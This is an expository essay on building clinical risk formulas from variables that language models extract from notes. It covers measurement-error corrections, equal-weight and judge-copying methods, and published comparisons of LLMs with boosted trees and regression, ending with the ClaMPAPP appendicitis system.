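An accuracy of 84% is hard to judge without knowing how well people would do. Spaanderman and colleagues ran 15 freely downloadable models on pathology and radiology reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. They also measured how well human annotators agreed with one another where several had annotated the same reports. They scored most variables by balanced accuracy or the share of exact matches, and free-text answers by similarity of meaning.

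Averaged over all variables, the best model's score was close to the annotators' agreement in every set, though results varied widely between variables. The model scored 0.81 on melanoma reports, where the annotators' agreement was 0.76, and 0.85 on brain scans of patients with suspected dementia, where agreement was 0.88.

| Variable | Best model | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Count of dividing cells (melanoma) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
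| Tumour location (soft-tissue tumours, English) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cancer in blood vessels (sarcoma) | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Reason for the pathology request (soft-tissue tumours, Dutch) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Number of strokes in the cerebellum (brain scans) | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Dead tissue in the tumour (sarcoma) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Spread into the surrounding fascia (sarcoma) | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Whether the report is a revision (melanoma) | 0.30 | 0.59 |

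The model and the annotators both have low scores on the reason for the pathology request. Since people couldn't agree on it either, the definition probably needs rewriting, or the reports don't contain the answer. For dead tissue, annotators mostly agreed and the model did much worse, which points to a problem with the extraction. The sarcoma averages, 0.76 for the model and 0.78 for the annotators, don't show this difference.

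The comparison also somewhat favors the models. Spaanderman and colleagues scored each model against the annotators' final, agreed answers, but scored the annotators against each other. If two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree in only 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model as accurate as either of them would score 90% against the correct answers and appear to beat them. A model that matches the annotators' agreement rate may therefore be less accurate than a trained annotator.

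Model size mattered little above a certain point. Large, medium and small general models averaged 0.78, 0.77 and 0.77, while tiny ones averaged 0.57 and models specially trained on medical text 0.73. Spaanderman and colleagues found that careful definitions often improved results more than trying several large models. For liver tumours, which had the highest average score at 0.95, the team used the first annotations to develop the instructions. The instructions then exposed gaps and ambiguities in the annotations, and the team corrected both. Correcting the reference answers while looking at the model's output can make the two agree without making either more accurate, so a builder who follows this example should set aside some annotated reports before the revisions begin.

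## Fitting the formula to variables that contain errors

Extraction produces a table of past cases, with one row per case and one column per variable. If someone also recorded the outcomes, a program can calculate a weight for each variable. Some values will be wrong because extractors, like human annotators, misread files, and these errors change the weights.

### Logistic regression and boosted trees

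The usual formula for a yes-or-no outcome is a logistic regression. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each variable multiplies the odds by its own factor. Suppose a patient with no warning signs has odds of death of 0.05, and that confusion triples the odds and high urea doubles them. A patient with both has odds of 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.30, which is a risk of 0.30/1.30, or 23%. The weight of a variable is the logarithm of its factor, and fitting the formula means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible.

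With many variables and few cases, those weights partly reflect chance. If only two patients had a rare symptom and both died, the best-fitting weight for that symptom is infinite. Penalised regression prevents this by subtracting a penalty from the measure of fit. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, so a variable gets a large weight only if many cases support it. The builder tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one whose formula best predicts cases left out of the fitting.

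Boosted trees are more flexible than a regression. The program starts with the same prediction for every patient, then adds small decision trees one at a time, often hundreds of them, each correcting part of the remaining error. A tree can split the patients by age and then by fever, so it can fit a larger effect of fever in older patients. A regression can do that only if the builder adds a variable for the combination of age and fever.

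As a rough guide, Dawes says that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. Five variables would need 75 to 100 cases, and the 105 questions that the radiologist wrote for CHiLL would need about 1,600 to 2,100. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, the number of cases that had the outcome matters more than the total, so the SNOW study, with 11 recurrences, had very little data to learn from. Adding a penalty to the regression somewhat reduces the number of cases needed, and boosted trees usually need more cases than a regression does.

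More cases don't guarantee that the flexible formula wins, because it may have to work somewhere new. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, analyse a formula trained at one hospital and used at another. They split the best prediction rule at each hospital into a linear part, which a plain weighted sum can express, and a remainder g made up of curves, thresholds and combinations. They assume that both hospitals have the same mix of patients and the same linear part. A flexible formula carries the first hospital's remainder, g₁, to the second hospital, where the true remainder is g₂. Its average squared error there, minus that of the linear formula, is

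‖g₁‖² − 2⟨g₁, g₂⟩

where ‖g₁‖² is the average square of the first remainder and ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is the average product of the two. If the second hospital has the same pattern at 40% of the strength, the difference is ‖g₁‖² × (1 − 0.8), which is positive, so the linear formula predicts better. At 60% strength the flexible formula does. A pattern can therefore be real in both places and still do harm when the formula applies it at full strength. Small samples favour the linear formula further if the flexible one has the larger estimation error, as it often does.

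Lin and colleagues think such patterns weaken because recorded variables stand in for things that nobody recorded. But a plain regression can learn to treat "urea not mentioned" as a sign of low risk as easily as boosted trees can, and it is then equally wrong at a hospital that tests everyone. So linearity protects only against unstable patterns that are nonlinear. It is therefore better to run the final test on a whole hospital or a later year that was held back, since a random split of one hospital's records can't reveal the problem.

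### Equal weights

When there are too few outcomes to fit weights, Dawes suggests giving every variable equal weight. The builder decides whether a higher value of each variable goes with a more or less likely outcome, rescales all the variables to the same average and spread, and adds or subtracts each one accordingly. Without the rescaling, an entrance test score in the hundreds would affect the total far more than a grade average between 3 and 4.

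Dawes tried this on psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, using their test scores, grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how the faculty would later rate them. The equal-weight sum correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. A regression fitted on half the students and tested on the other half reached 0.38. The admissions committee's own ratings reached 0.19, though that figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

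Equal weights work because the exact weights matter less than one would expect. If X and Y are unrelated variables with the same spread, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different variable. The signs of the weights still have to be right, so somebody has to know whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction.

If a search proposes six language-model variables that all measure how carefully someone wrote a text, an equal-weight sum counts carefulness six times. It also gives a badly extracted variable as much influence as a reliable one. The sum is a score and doesn't give the risk directly, so the builder still needs some outcome data to find out what share of cases with a given score had the outcome.

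### Copying a judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found another way to get weights without outcomes. A regression fitted to an expert's past judgements gives the weights that best reproduce those judgements. The formula then replaces the expert on new cases.

Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged, from 11 personality-test scores, how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86% of the formulas agreed with those diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. When Goldberg built each formula from about 86 patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate than their psychologists.

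A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. They get tired or distracted, and give different answers to the same case on different days. The copy keeps the expert's average policy and drops the variation. An equation known as the lens model gives the size of the effect. The correlation between a judge's ratings and the truth is

G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the variables predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's predictions. G is the correlation between those two sums, and C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. The copy always follows its weighted sum, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term is zero, and its correlation with the truth is G·Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which gives the copy a correlation of 0.31. The psychologist's Rₛ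 was 0.77, so inconsistency reduced the first term to 0.24. The second term, which reflects insight beyond the weighted sum, added less than 0.05, bringing the psychologist's correlation to 0.28.

If a language model is the judge, the builder would ask it for direct predictions on a few hundred old files, then fit a regression that reproduces those predictions from the extracted variables. New cases would need only the extractor and the fitted formula. This would remove some noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It would also remove the influence of details that have no variable. This improves predictions if the detail is irrelevant, such as a patient's career as a pianist, but makes them worse if it matters to the outcome, as recent chemotherapy might.

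Averaging several answers from the model is a simpler way to reduce the noise. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35 and a formula copying that average reached 0.33, so copying no longer helped. But the psychologists made different systematic errors, which partly cancelled out, while repeated runs of one model share the same ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend repeated runs to measure variation, and warn that a perfectly stable measure can still be systematically wrong. A formula that copies a judge also copies the judge's systematic errors, such as overrating chest pain in every file.

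Dawes also doubted that the judge's policy deserved much of the credit. If it did, the copied weights should beat weights drawn at random with the right signs. These are the average correlations with the truth in four sets of judgements:

| Task | Judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
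| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the copies overall, and equal weights beat the copies every time. So most of the benefit came from adding up the right variables consistently. Anyone who copies a language model's predictions should compare the copy with an equal-weight sum, which takes no extra work.

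The regression on real outcomes was clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases per variable. The student grades had nine cases per variable, well below Dawes's threshold.

### What misread values do to the risks

All these methods assume that the recorded values are right. Suppose the extractor makes mistakes about a yes-or-no trait that is present in 30% of cases. The outcome follows in 40% of cases with the trait and 10% of cases without it. The extractor finds the trait in 80% of the cases that have it (a sensitivity of 0.8) and wrongly reports it in 10% of the cases that don't (a specificity of 0.9). Both rates are the same whether or not the outcome follows.

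Out of 1,000 cases, 300 have the trait, and 120 of those have the outcome. Of the 700 without the trait, 70 have the outcome. The extractor then sorts the cases as follows:

| What the extractor records | Cases that have the trait | Cases that lack it | Total | Total with the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 240 | 70 | 310 | 96 + 7 = 103 | 33.2% |
| Absent | 60 | 630 | 690 | 24 + 63 = 87 | 12.6% |

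The 70 false alarms have a risk of only 10%, so they lower the risk in the "present" group below 40%. The 60 missed cases have a risk of 40%, so they raise the risk in the "absent" group above 10%. The odds ratio is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. It also falls, from (0.40/0.60) / (0.10/0.90) = 6.0 with the true values to (103/207) / (87/603), or about 3.4, with the extracted values.

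Now suppose the builder fitted the formula on values that people had carefully coded by hand, and then used the extractor for new cases. The formula will give a risk of 40% to everyone recorded as having the trait, although only 33.2% of them will have the outcome, and 10% to everyone else, although 12.6% will. Comparing the average predicted risk with the overall outcome rate won't reveal these errors, because the formula predicts 193 outcomes in 1,000 cases and 190 occur.

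The remedy is to run the extractor on the past cases as well and fit the formula to the values it extracts. The fitted risks are then 33.2% and 12.6%, which are correct for cases that come through the same extractor. With several variables, refitting also moves weight from badly extracted variables to well extracted ones. If the formula is a published score such as CURB-65, the hospital can keep the points and recalculate the death rate for each total computed from extracted values.

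Refitting doesn't recover the information lost through extraction errors. This single variable has an AUC of 0.70 with true values and 0.64 with extracted values, whichever set of risks the formula assigns to the extracted values.

The refitted risks also depend on how common the trait is. In a hospital where only 10% of patients have it, the same extractor would correctly report the trait in 80 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly report it in 90. The risk in the "present" group would fall to 24%, although neither the extractor nor the disease had changed. A new version of the language model can also shift the risks by changing the error rates.

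### Errors that depend on the outcome

The calculation changes if the extractor's error rates differ for people who go on to have the outcome. Suppose the past files contain some notes written after a patient's death that mention every earlier symptom or suggest symptoms the patient never had. Among patients with the outcome, the extractor then reports the trait in 95% of those who had it and 30% of those who didn't. Its error rates for everyone else are unchanged.

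The "present" group now has 342 cases, 135 of them with the outcome, and the "absent" group has 658, with 55. The risks are 39.5% and 8.4%. The odds ratio is 7.2, higher than the true 6.0, so the misread variable looks more useful than a correct one would. But new patients have no notes from after the outcome, so the extractor's error rates return to their ordinary levels, and the real risks in the two groups are 33.2% and 12.6%. Fitting on extracted values doesn't help here because the past and future values come from different kinds of file.

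A halo effect also makes errors depend on the outcome. If a patient sounds gravely ill, the extractor may record "new confusion: yes" on thin evidence. This happens with new patients too, so the predictions can remain accurate. But the variable now partly measures how ill the patient sounds, a problem called concept leakage, and someone who reads the formula will think that confusion matters more than it does.

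A reviewer can look for either problem by manually checking some cases with the outcome and some without it, then comparing the extractor's error rates in the two groups.

The outcome may also have been in the language model's training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first half of descriptions of US Congress bills from a sample of 10,000. The model completed 344 descriptions word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore everything after a bill's introduction. Ludwig and colleagues recommend testing on documents newer than the model's published weights, or on confidential files that were never public.

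### Predicting an outcome and estimating an effect

Ludwig and colleagues distinguish between using a language model's output for prediction and using it for estimation. For prediction, the model's training data must not overlap with the test cases in a way that makes the result look better than it is. A formula fitted to extracted values for this purpose needs no further correction for ordinary misreading. Someone who wants to know how strongly a trait is related to an outcome has an estimation problem, and for them the 33.2% and 12.6% are wrong. They give a gap of 20.6 percentage points, while the true gap is 30.

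A hand-checked sample can be used to correct the observed gap in risk. Checking would show that 77.4% of the cases recorded as "present" really have the trait, as do 8.7% of those recorded as "absent". The difference is 68.7 percentage points, so the observed gap is 0.30 × 0.687 = 0.206, and dividing 0.206 by 0.687 recovers the true gap of 0.30. This correction works only if the errors don't depend on the outcome. The corrected gap also shouldn't be used in a formula that will receive extracted values, because the formula would again give the wrong risks of 40% and 10%.

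*Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) extends this correction to many variables at once, in a regression that models patient survival time. The company that extracts the data regresses each true variable on all the extracted ones in a hand-checked sample, and publishes the resulting grid of slopes. Researchers can then use the grid to correct the fitted weights without seeing the checked records. The grid is necessary because errors in one variable can distort the weight of another. For example, if the extractor overestimates the age of treated patients, the weight on treatment can be wrong. Two extractors with identical precision, recall and F1 can therefore distort the weights differently. The correction is approximate and most reliable when the extraction is already fairly accurate.

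Sometimes the language model supplies the outcome instead, such as a rating of how ill each patient seems. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows how errors in the outcome can bias an estimate even when they average zero. If the model rates women half a point too high and men half a point too low, and there are equal numbers of each, the average error is zero but the estimated difference between women and men is off by a full point. Ludwig and colleagues correct this by regressing the errors in the hand-checked sample on the same predictors, here the patient's sex, and subtracting the result from the original estimate. Naoki Egami and colleagues correct the individual labels, using a method called design-based supervised learning. If people check one case in 20, each error they find counts 20 times, to account for errors in the cases they didn't check. The lecture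 slides *LLMs for Social Science* note that the method also works for variables used as predictors.

Ludwig and colleagues tested their correction on samples of 5,000 congressional bills, using human labels for 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, predictor, model and prompt. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to the truth on average. They were also always more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the model's labels for the other 4,750 bills were useful despite their errors.

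Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, show that without a correction, the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre, so more data only narrows them around the wrong value. They used a highly accurate classifier to record whether advertised jobs allowed remote work, then estimated the link between remote work and wages in each occupation. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected intervals. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of measurement could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Correction restored valid results but widened the intervals, and combining several open models recovered much of the lost precision.

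Sources differ on how many cases people need to check. Ludwig and colleagues got similar results with as few as 125, while *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that correction methods became unstable below 200. A few hundred is a sensible minimum, but rare traits require more. If 5% of people have a trait, 200 random cases would include only about ten of them. The checkers should choose cases at random, because a sample of short, clear notes would make the extractor look more accurate than it is.

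## Comparing the two designs on equal terms

If a formula fitted to a thousand past patients predicts better than a language model given none of their data, the formula may combine the facts better, or it may do better only because it was fitted to known outcomes. If the two methods used different source material, the formula may also have had better information. Comparing only these two methods cannot separate these explanations.

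### Five methods on the same cases

A full test would run five methods on the same held-back cases.

| Method | What it works from | What combines the information | Use of past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | Whole text | Language model | None |
| Rescaled direct prediction | Whole text | Language model | Correct the size of the risks |
| Variables-only prediction | Extracted variables | Language model | None |
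| Extraction plus formula | Extracted variables | Formula | Fit the weights |
| Text-trained model | Whole text | A model fitted to the text | Fit the whole model |

ClaMPAPP, the appendicitis system, uses extraction plus formula, a design that *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) calls "LLM-as-interface, ML-as-predictor". A text-trained model can be a regression on word frequencies, like the one that beat CHiLL's extracted answers, or a fine-tuned language model, which is trained further on files with known outcomes.

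Rescaling changes the size of the model's risks but not the order in which it ranks the patients. The builder uses past cases to fit two numbers, k and b, in

new odds = k × (old odds)^b

With k = 1/8 and b = 1, a risk of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 33% (odds of 0.5), and a risk of 50% becomes 11%. The ranking, and so the AUC, stays the same as long as b is positive.

Some invented results show what each pair of methods can reveal.

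| Change of method | Change in AUC | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction to rescaled direct prediction | 0.76 to 0.76 | Nothing in AUC; the benefit is in calibration |
| Direct prediction to variables-only prediction | 0.76 to 0.72 | What the model loses without the rest of the text |
| Variables-only prediction to extraction plus formula | 0.72 to 0.80 | The effect of fitted weights in place of the model's judgement |
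| Extraction plus formula to text-trained model | 0.80 to 0.83 | What extraction loses when both methods have outcomes |

A study that compared only direct prediction with extraction plus a formula would report a gain of 0.04. The fitted weights actually added 0.08, but the missing text offset half of that gain.

The step from 0.72 to 0.80 still mixes two changes, because the formula had past outcomes and the language model didn't. A tester can separate them by putting solved cases in the model's prompt, or by withholding the outcomes from the formula and weighting its variables equally. To measure how much the language model's misreading worsens the predictions, the tester can fit and run the same formula on variables that people have coded.

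*ClinStructor* (2025) gives real figures for the last row of the table, though with a small language model in place of the formula. The task was to predict which patients would die. One set of small models learned from full admission notes, and another learned from 50 questions and answers that a larger model had extracted from those notes. With a Llama model as the extractor, the best scores were 0.889 from the notes and 0.860 from the answers. With a Qwen model, they were 0.882 and 0.869. Both sets of models learned from the same outcomes, so extraction lowered the best score by between 0.01 and 0.03.

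### What makes comparisons unfair

Most published comparisons set a trained formula against a language model that has not been trained on the task. In the full title of *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the more effective models "locally trained". The result can depend on how much training data the formula gets. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) predicted hospital deaths from tables of measurements. GPT-5, with no training on the task, had an AUC of 0.81. AdaCare, a neural network designed for health records, had an AUC of 0.80 after training on ten cases and 0.94 after training on the full set.

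Using the same cut-off for every method can also make the comparison unfair. If every method has to flag patients at a predicted risk of 50%, one that consistently overestimates or underestimates risk will do badly even if it ranks patients well. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) avoids this by choosing a cut-off for each method on one group of patients and applying it unchanged to another. For deaths in intensive care, the chosen cut-offs were all between 15% and 25%.

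Some test notes come from the same table that the formula uses, as several of TEMED-LLM's did. These notes contain only facts that the formula has variables for, so direct prediction can't benefit from extra facts, such as the pneumonia patient's chemotherapy.

Hindsight leakage can favour methods that read whole documents. The best language model in *ClinicRealm* had an AUC of 0.91 on notes from the first 24 hours in hospital and 0.98 on discharge summaries, which doctors write once the outcome is known. The notes and summaries came from different datasets, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries leak information about the outcome, even after they deleted words such as "deceased". *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* (2025) may have a similar problem. Its Llama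 model, given worked examples and retrieved reference text, scored slightly higher than boosted trees (F1 of 0.47 against 0.45), but the text it read included a discharge diagnosis.

Results also go out of date, so a failure by a 2024 model is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models, however, may have memorised a public dataset along with its answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested for this by removing every case of one class from the examples, such as every malignant tumour, and then asking about the removed cases. A method that learns only from the examples should get all of these wrong, because it can't name a class it has never seen. Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly all of them right in a well-known breast cancer dataset.

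### The same variables with a different combiner

In several studies, researchers gave a formula and a language model the same variables from existing records. These studies test how well each method combines the variables and how access to outcomes affects its predictions, but they don't test how well a model extracts variables from text.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues, in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models in Intensive Care Unit Mortality* (2026), studied intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. They had earlier fitted boosted trees to data from 1,016 patients, using 18 variables such as pupil size and level of consciousness. They then gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, the same variables for 435 other patients and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. Of the 435 patients, 86 died.

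They tried four prompts, with or without examples and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. The balanced cut-off in the table gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy at a 50% cut-off | Balanced cut-off | Accuracy at balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.913 | 88% | 16% | 83% |
| ChatGPT, plain request | 0.874 | 64% | 86% | 76% |
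| ChatGPT with examples | 0.861 | 50% | 86% | 76% |
| ChatGPT with reasoning | 0.868 | 70% | 88% | 75% |
| ChatGPT with both | 0.864 | 72% | 74% | 76% |

At a 50% cut-off, ChatGPT with examples was 38 percentage points less accurate than the trees. At balanced cut-offs the gap was seven points, so most of the original gap came from the scale of ChatGPT's risk estimates. ChatGPT's balanced cut-offs must come from the test patients, since it was given no others apart from the examples, and this slightly inflates its accuracy. The gap in AUC, about 0.04 to 0.05, is more serious because rescaling the estimates can't remove it.

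ChatGPT ranked the patients worse, but it had much less to learn from. The trees were trained on outcomes for about a thousand patients from the same three hospitals, while ChatGPT was given either no outcomes or a few examples that were all deaths. Kuo and colleagues admit that these examples may have raised its risk estimates. They also ran each prompt only once, with all 435 patients in a single batch.

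ChatGPT's ranking of the variables only partly matched their influence in the trees. For example, it ranked the score for a patient's movement responses highly, but the trees hardly used it. ChatGPT could still be right that movement responses matter medically. They are one of three parts of a standard coma scale, and the movement part may add little once a formula uses the eye-opening part. Outcome data can show how much two variables overlap among these patients, which is hard to work out from general medical knowledge.

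*Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models* (Markus and Seinen, 2025) found a larger gap in Dutch family-practice records. The variables were age, sex and 47 yes-or-no items such as "asthma" and "steroids prescribed". A penalised regression had an AUC of 0.84 for predicting dementia within five years, compared with 0.74 for a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on the task. For heart failure or stroke in people with diabetes, the figures were 0.78 and 0.68. The Qwen3 model was fairly small, and the regression was trained on about 23,000 patients for dementia and 6,800 for the other task.

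Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani and colleagues, in *Large language models versus classical machine learning performance in COVID-19 mortality prediction* (2025), used records of 9,134 patients. The best formulas were boosted trees and a random forest (which averages many decision trees), with an F1 of 0.87 on patients from the same source and 0.83 on patients from elsewhere. GPT-4, without training on these records, had an F1 of 0.43.

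In this study, fine-tuning on patients with known outcomes also improved a language model's predictions. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7b, a small open model, identified only 1% of the patients who died, so its F1 can't have been much above 0.02, even if every patient it flagged did die. After fine-tuning, it identified 79% of the deaths and had an F1 of 0.74 on the outside patients, which closed most of the gap with the formulas' 0.83. Some of that improvement may come from a change in the cut-off for predicting death. A model that predicts survival for nearly everyone could still rank patients reasonably well by risk, and F1 doesn't measure ranking.

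In *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* (Shin, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), language models did slightly better than a logistic regression at telling 99 people with the disease from 23 healthy people, using ten variables from movement examinations, a smell test and brain scans. Performance was measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 for the patients and the F1 for the healthy people. The best language models, with four or six solved cases in the prompt, reached 0.987, compared with 0.960 for the logistic regression, which was fitted to 990 people.

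In a test group of 122 people, a score of 0.960 means three errors and 0.987 means one. The language models also had an advantage because Shin and colleagues tried eight or more combinations of prompt format and number of examples for each model, then reported the one that did best on the test group. They barely tuned the regression. On 31 people who joined the study later, the regression made three errors and the language models made between one and five.

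The result is still impressive for models with so few examples. GPT-4o scored 0.961 with no examples, matching the regression. But the task was easy, because the ten variables include the examination and scan results that doctors use to diagnose the disease. The language models also benefited indirectly from outcomes, because Shin and colleagues had used formulas and the training group's outcomes to pick the ten most informative of 70 variables.

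### Calibration

The Parkinson's study collected diagnoses rather than risk estimates, so it has no probabilities to check for calibration. Kuo and colleagues collected risk estimates but did not formally test calibration, and they warn against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration. Their figures still allow a simple check. If a method is well calibrated, we would expect at least half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% or more to die.

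| Method | Patients given 50% or more | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | about 67 | 50 (75%) |
| ChatGPT, plain request | about 237 | 83 (35%) |
| ChatGPT with examples | about 301 | 85 (28%) |
| ChatGPT with reasoning | about 200 | 77 (39%) |
| ChatGPT with both | about 192 | 77 (40%) |

All four prompts led ChatGPT to give risks that were much too high to use as stated. The wording of the request may be partly responsible. It asked for a probability representing the "relative" likelihood of death, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request for a ranking.

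Markus and Seinen found that the regression's predicted risks matched observed rates much better than the language model's did. The language model's predictions also fell within a narrow range and often repeated the same values. Rescaling can move a repeated value to the right level, but every patient who shared that value will still have the same predicted risk.

Rescaling needs far fewer past cases than fitting a weight for every variable, because it estimates only two numbers. But the correction applies only to the prompt and model it was fitted to. In Kuo's study, adding examples to the plain prompt raised the number of patients given a probability of 50% or more from about 237 to about 301, so a correction fitted to one prompt would have been wrong for the other.

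### When both sides have the same outcomes

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, removed the formula's usual advantage by giving the language models and the conventional methods the same 10, 20 or 50 solved cases. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 received the cases in their prompts, while the conventional methods, which included logistic regression and boosted trees, were trained on them. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia. All three datasets were released after the language models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

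On average, the language models did better with fewer than 50 cases. With ten cases, their AUCs were between 0.78 and 0.94. The advantage depended on context in the prompt, which named the disease and each measurement. This makes sense because ten sepsis patients include only one or two deaths, too few to fit reliable weights for 20 variables, whereas a language model has already learned from medical writing that a high lactate level is a bad sign.

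Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 and eight conventional methods the same training tables, but replaced the original columns with random mixtures of them so that the model could not recognise what any column meant. As the number of columns grew, the conventional methods held steady or improved, while Claude got worse. With about 16 columns or more, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

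In a further experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki added the correct answer as an extra column, and Claude found and copied it almost perfectly, even among 60 other columns. So it could read a wide table, but couldn't work out from examples how to weigh many columns together. Garnelo's employer builds specialised models for tables, which gives her a commercial interest in this result. The researchers did not let Claude run code. With code, it could have fitted a regression to the table, and the prediction would then have come from a formula.

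Fine-tuning also changes the comparison, because it lets the language model learn its weights from thousands of cases instead of from a prompt. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, a version of Mistral adapted to health records had an F1 of 0.45 for predicting deaths in intensive care, compared with 0.36 for boosted trees and 0.17 for an untrained language model. The adapted Mistral had the highest F1 on all four of the study's tasks.

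The old claim that formulas combine information better than experts therefore holds for language models only under some conditions. A formula fitted to hundreds or thousands of outcomes usually ranks cases better than a language model that has the same variables but hasn't been fine-tuned. With only ten or twenty outcomes, the model's background knowledge can let it rank cases better than the formula. A fine-tuned model can also beat the formula. Einhorn's regression, too, was fitted to outcomes that the pathologists didn't have.

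Testing the stronger claim, that judgement combines information badly even when neither the judge nor the formula has outcome data, requires a formula that isn't fitted to outcomes. Dawes's equal-weight sum would work, and a language model could choose the signs of the weights. Kuo, Shin and Bigan all compared their language models with fitted formulas, but not with the equal-weight sum.

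## Accuracy when the formula is trained on known outcomes

Most of the comparisons so far gave the formula and the language model a ready-made table of variables. ClaMPAPP, the system for predicting appendicitis in children, starts from a written note, so its accuracy also depends on how well a language model extracts the variables. The June 2026 paper that introduces it, *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, reports that extraction plus formula clearly outperformed direct prediction by the model at one hospital, but the result at a second hospital is much harder to interpret.

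### How ClaMPAPP works

ClaMPAPP processes each note in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, reads the note and fills in a schema of 36 variables. They cover the child's age and build, symptoms, blood and urine tests, ultrasound findings and length of stay in hospital.
2. A program compares the values with plausible ranges, such as 0 to 18 years for age and 35 to 42°C for body temperature. It replaces any value outside its range with "missing".
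3. Boosted trees turn the variables into a risk of appendicitis.
4. The language model writes a summary for the doctor that sets out the risk and the variables behind it.

If the extractor drops a decimal point and records 38.7°C as 387, moving that value to the nearest permitted one, 42°C, would turn a moderate fever into an extreme one. Recording it as missing loses the temperature but adds no false information. The trees can still use the incomplete record, because their training also determines which branch a case follows when a value is missing. The schema includes two standard appendicitis scores. Ordinary code calculates each score only if all its components are available, which stops the extractor from guessing a total when some findings are missing.

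The researchers trained the trees on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the system on 202 other children from Regensburg and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. Both hospitals supplied tables, not notes, so the researchers inserted each child's values into a template and had Llama 3.1 rewrite the result as natural English. They compared 41 of the rewritten notes with the original tables and found errors in about 3% of the values.

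These notes are easier to read than real ones because they have no abbreviations, copied passages or contradictions between doctors, and were written by the same model that extracted the variables. Like TEMED-LLM's notes, they contain almost no information outside the schema, which puts direct prediction at a disadvantage.

### The first hospital

Of the 202 Regensburg children, 86 had appendicitis. The other models in the table read the same notes and answered yes or no directly.

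| Method | Accuracy | Missed cases (of 86) | False alarms (of 116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 0.851 | 2 | 28 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 0.752 | 7 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.748 | 17 | 34 |
| MedGemma 4B (a small medical model) | 0.738 | 40 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 36 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 21 | 47 |

ClaMPAPP missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.5, so it did better however a hospital weighs the two kinds of error. The comparison with Llama is the most informative because the same model read the notes both times. Llama missed 21 cases when it made the diagnosis itself, while the system missed two when Llama only extracted variables for the trees.

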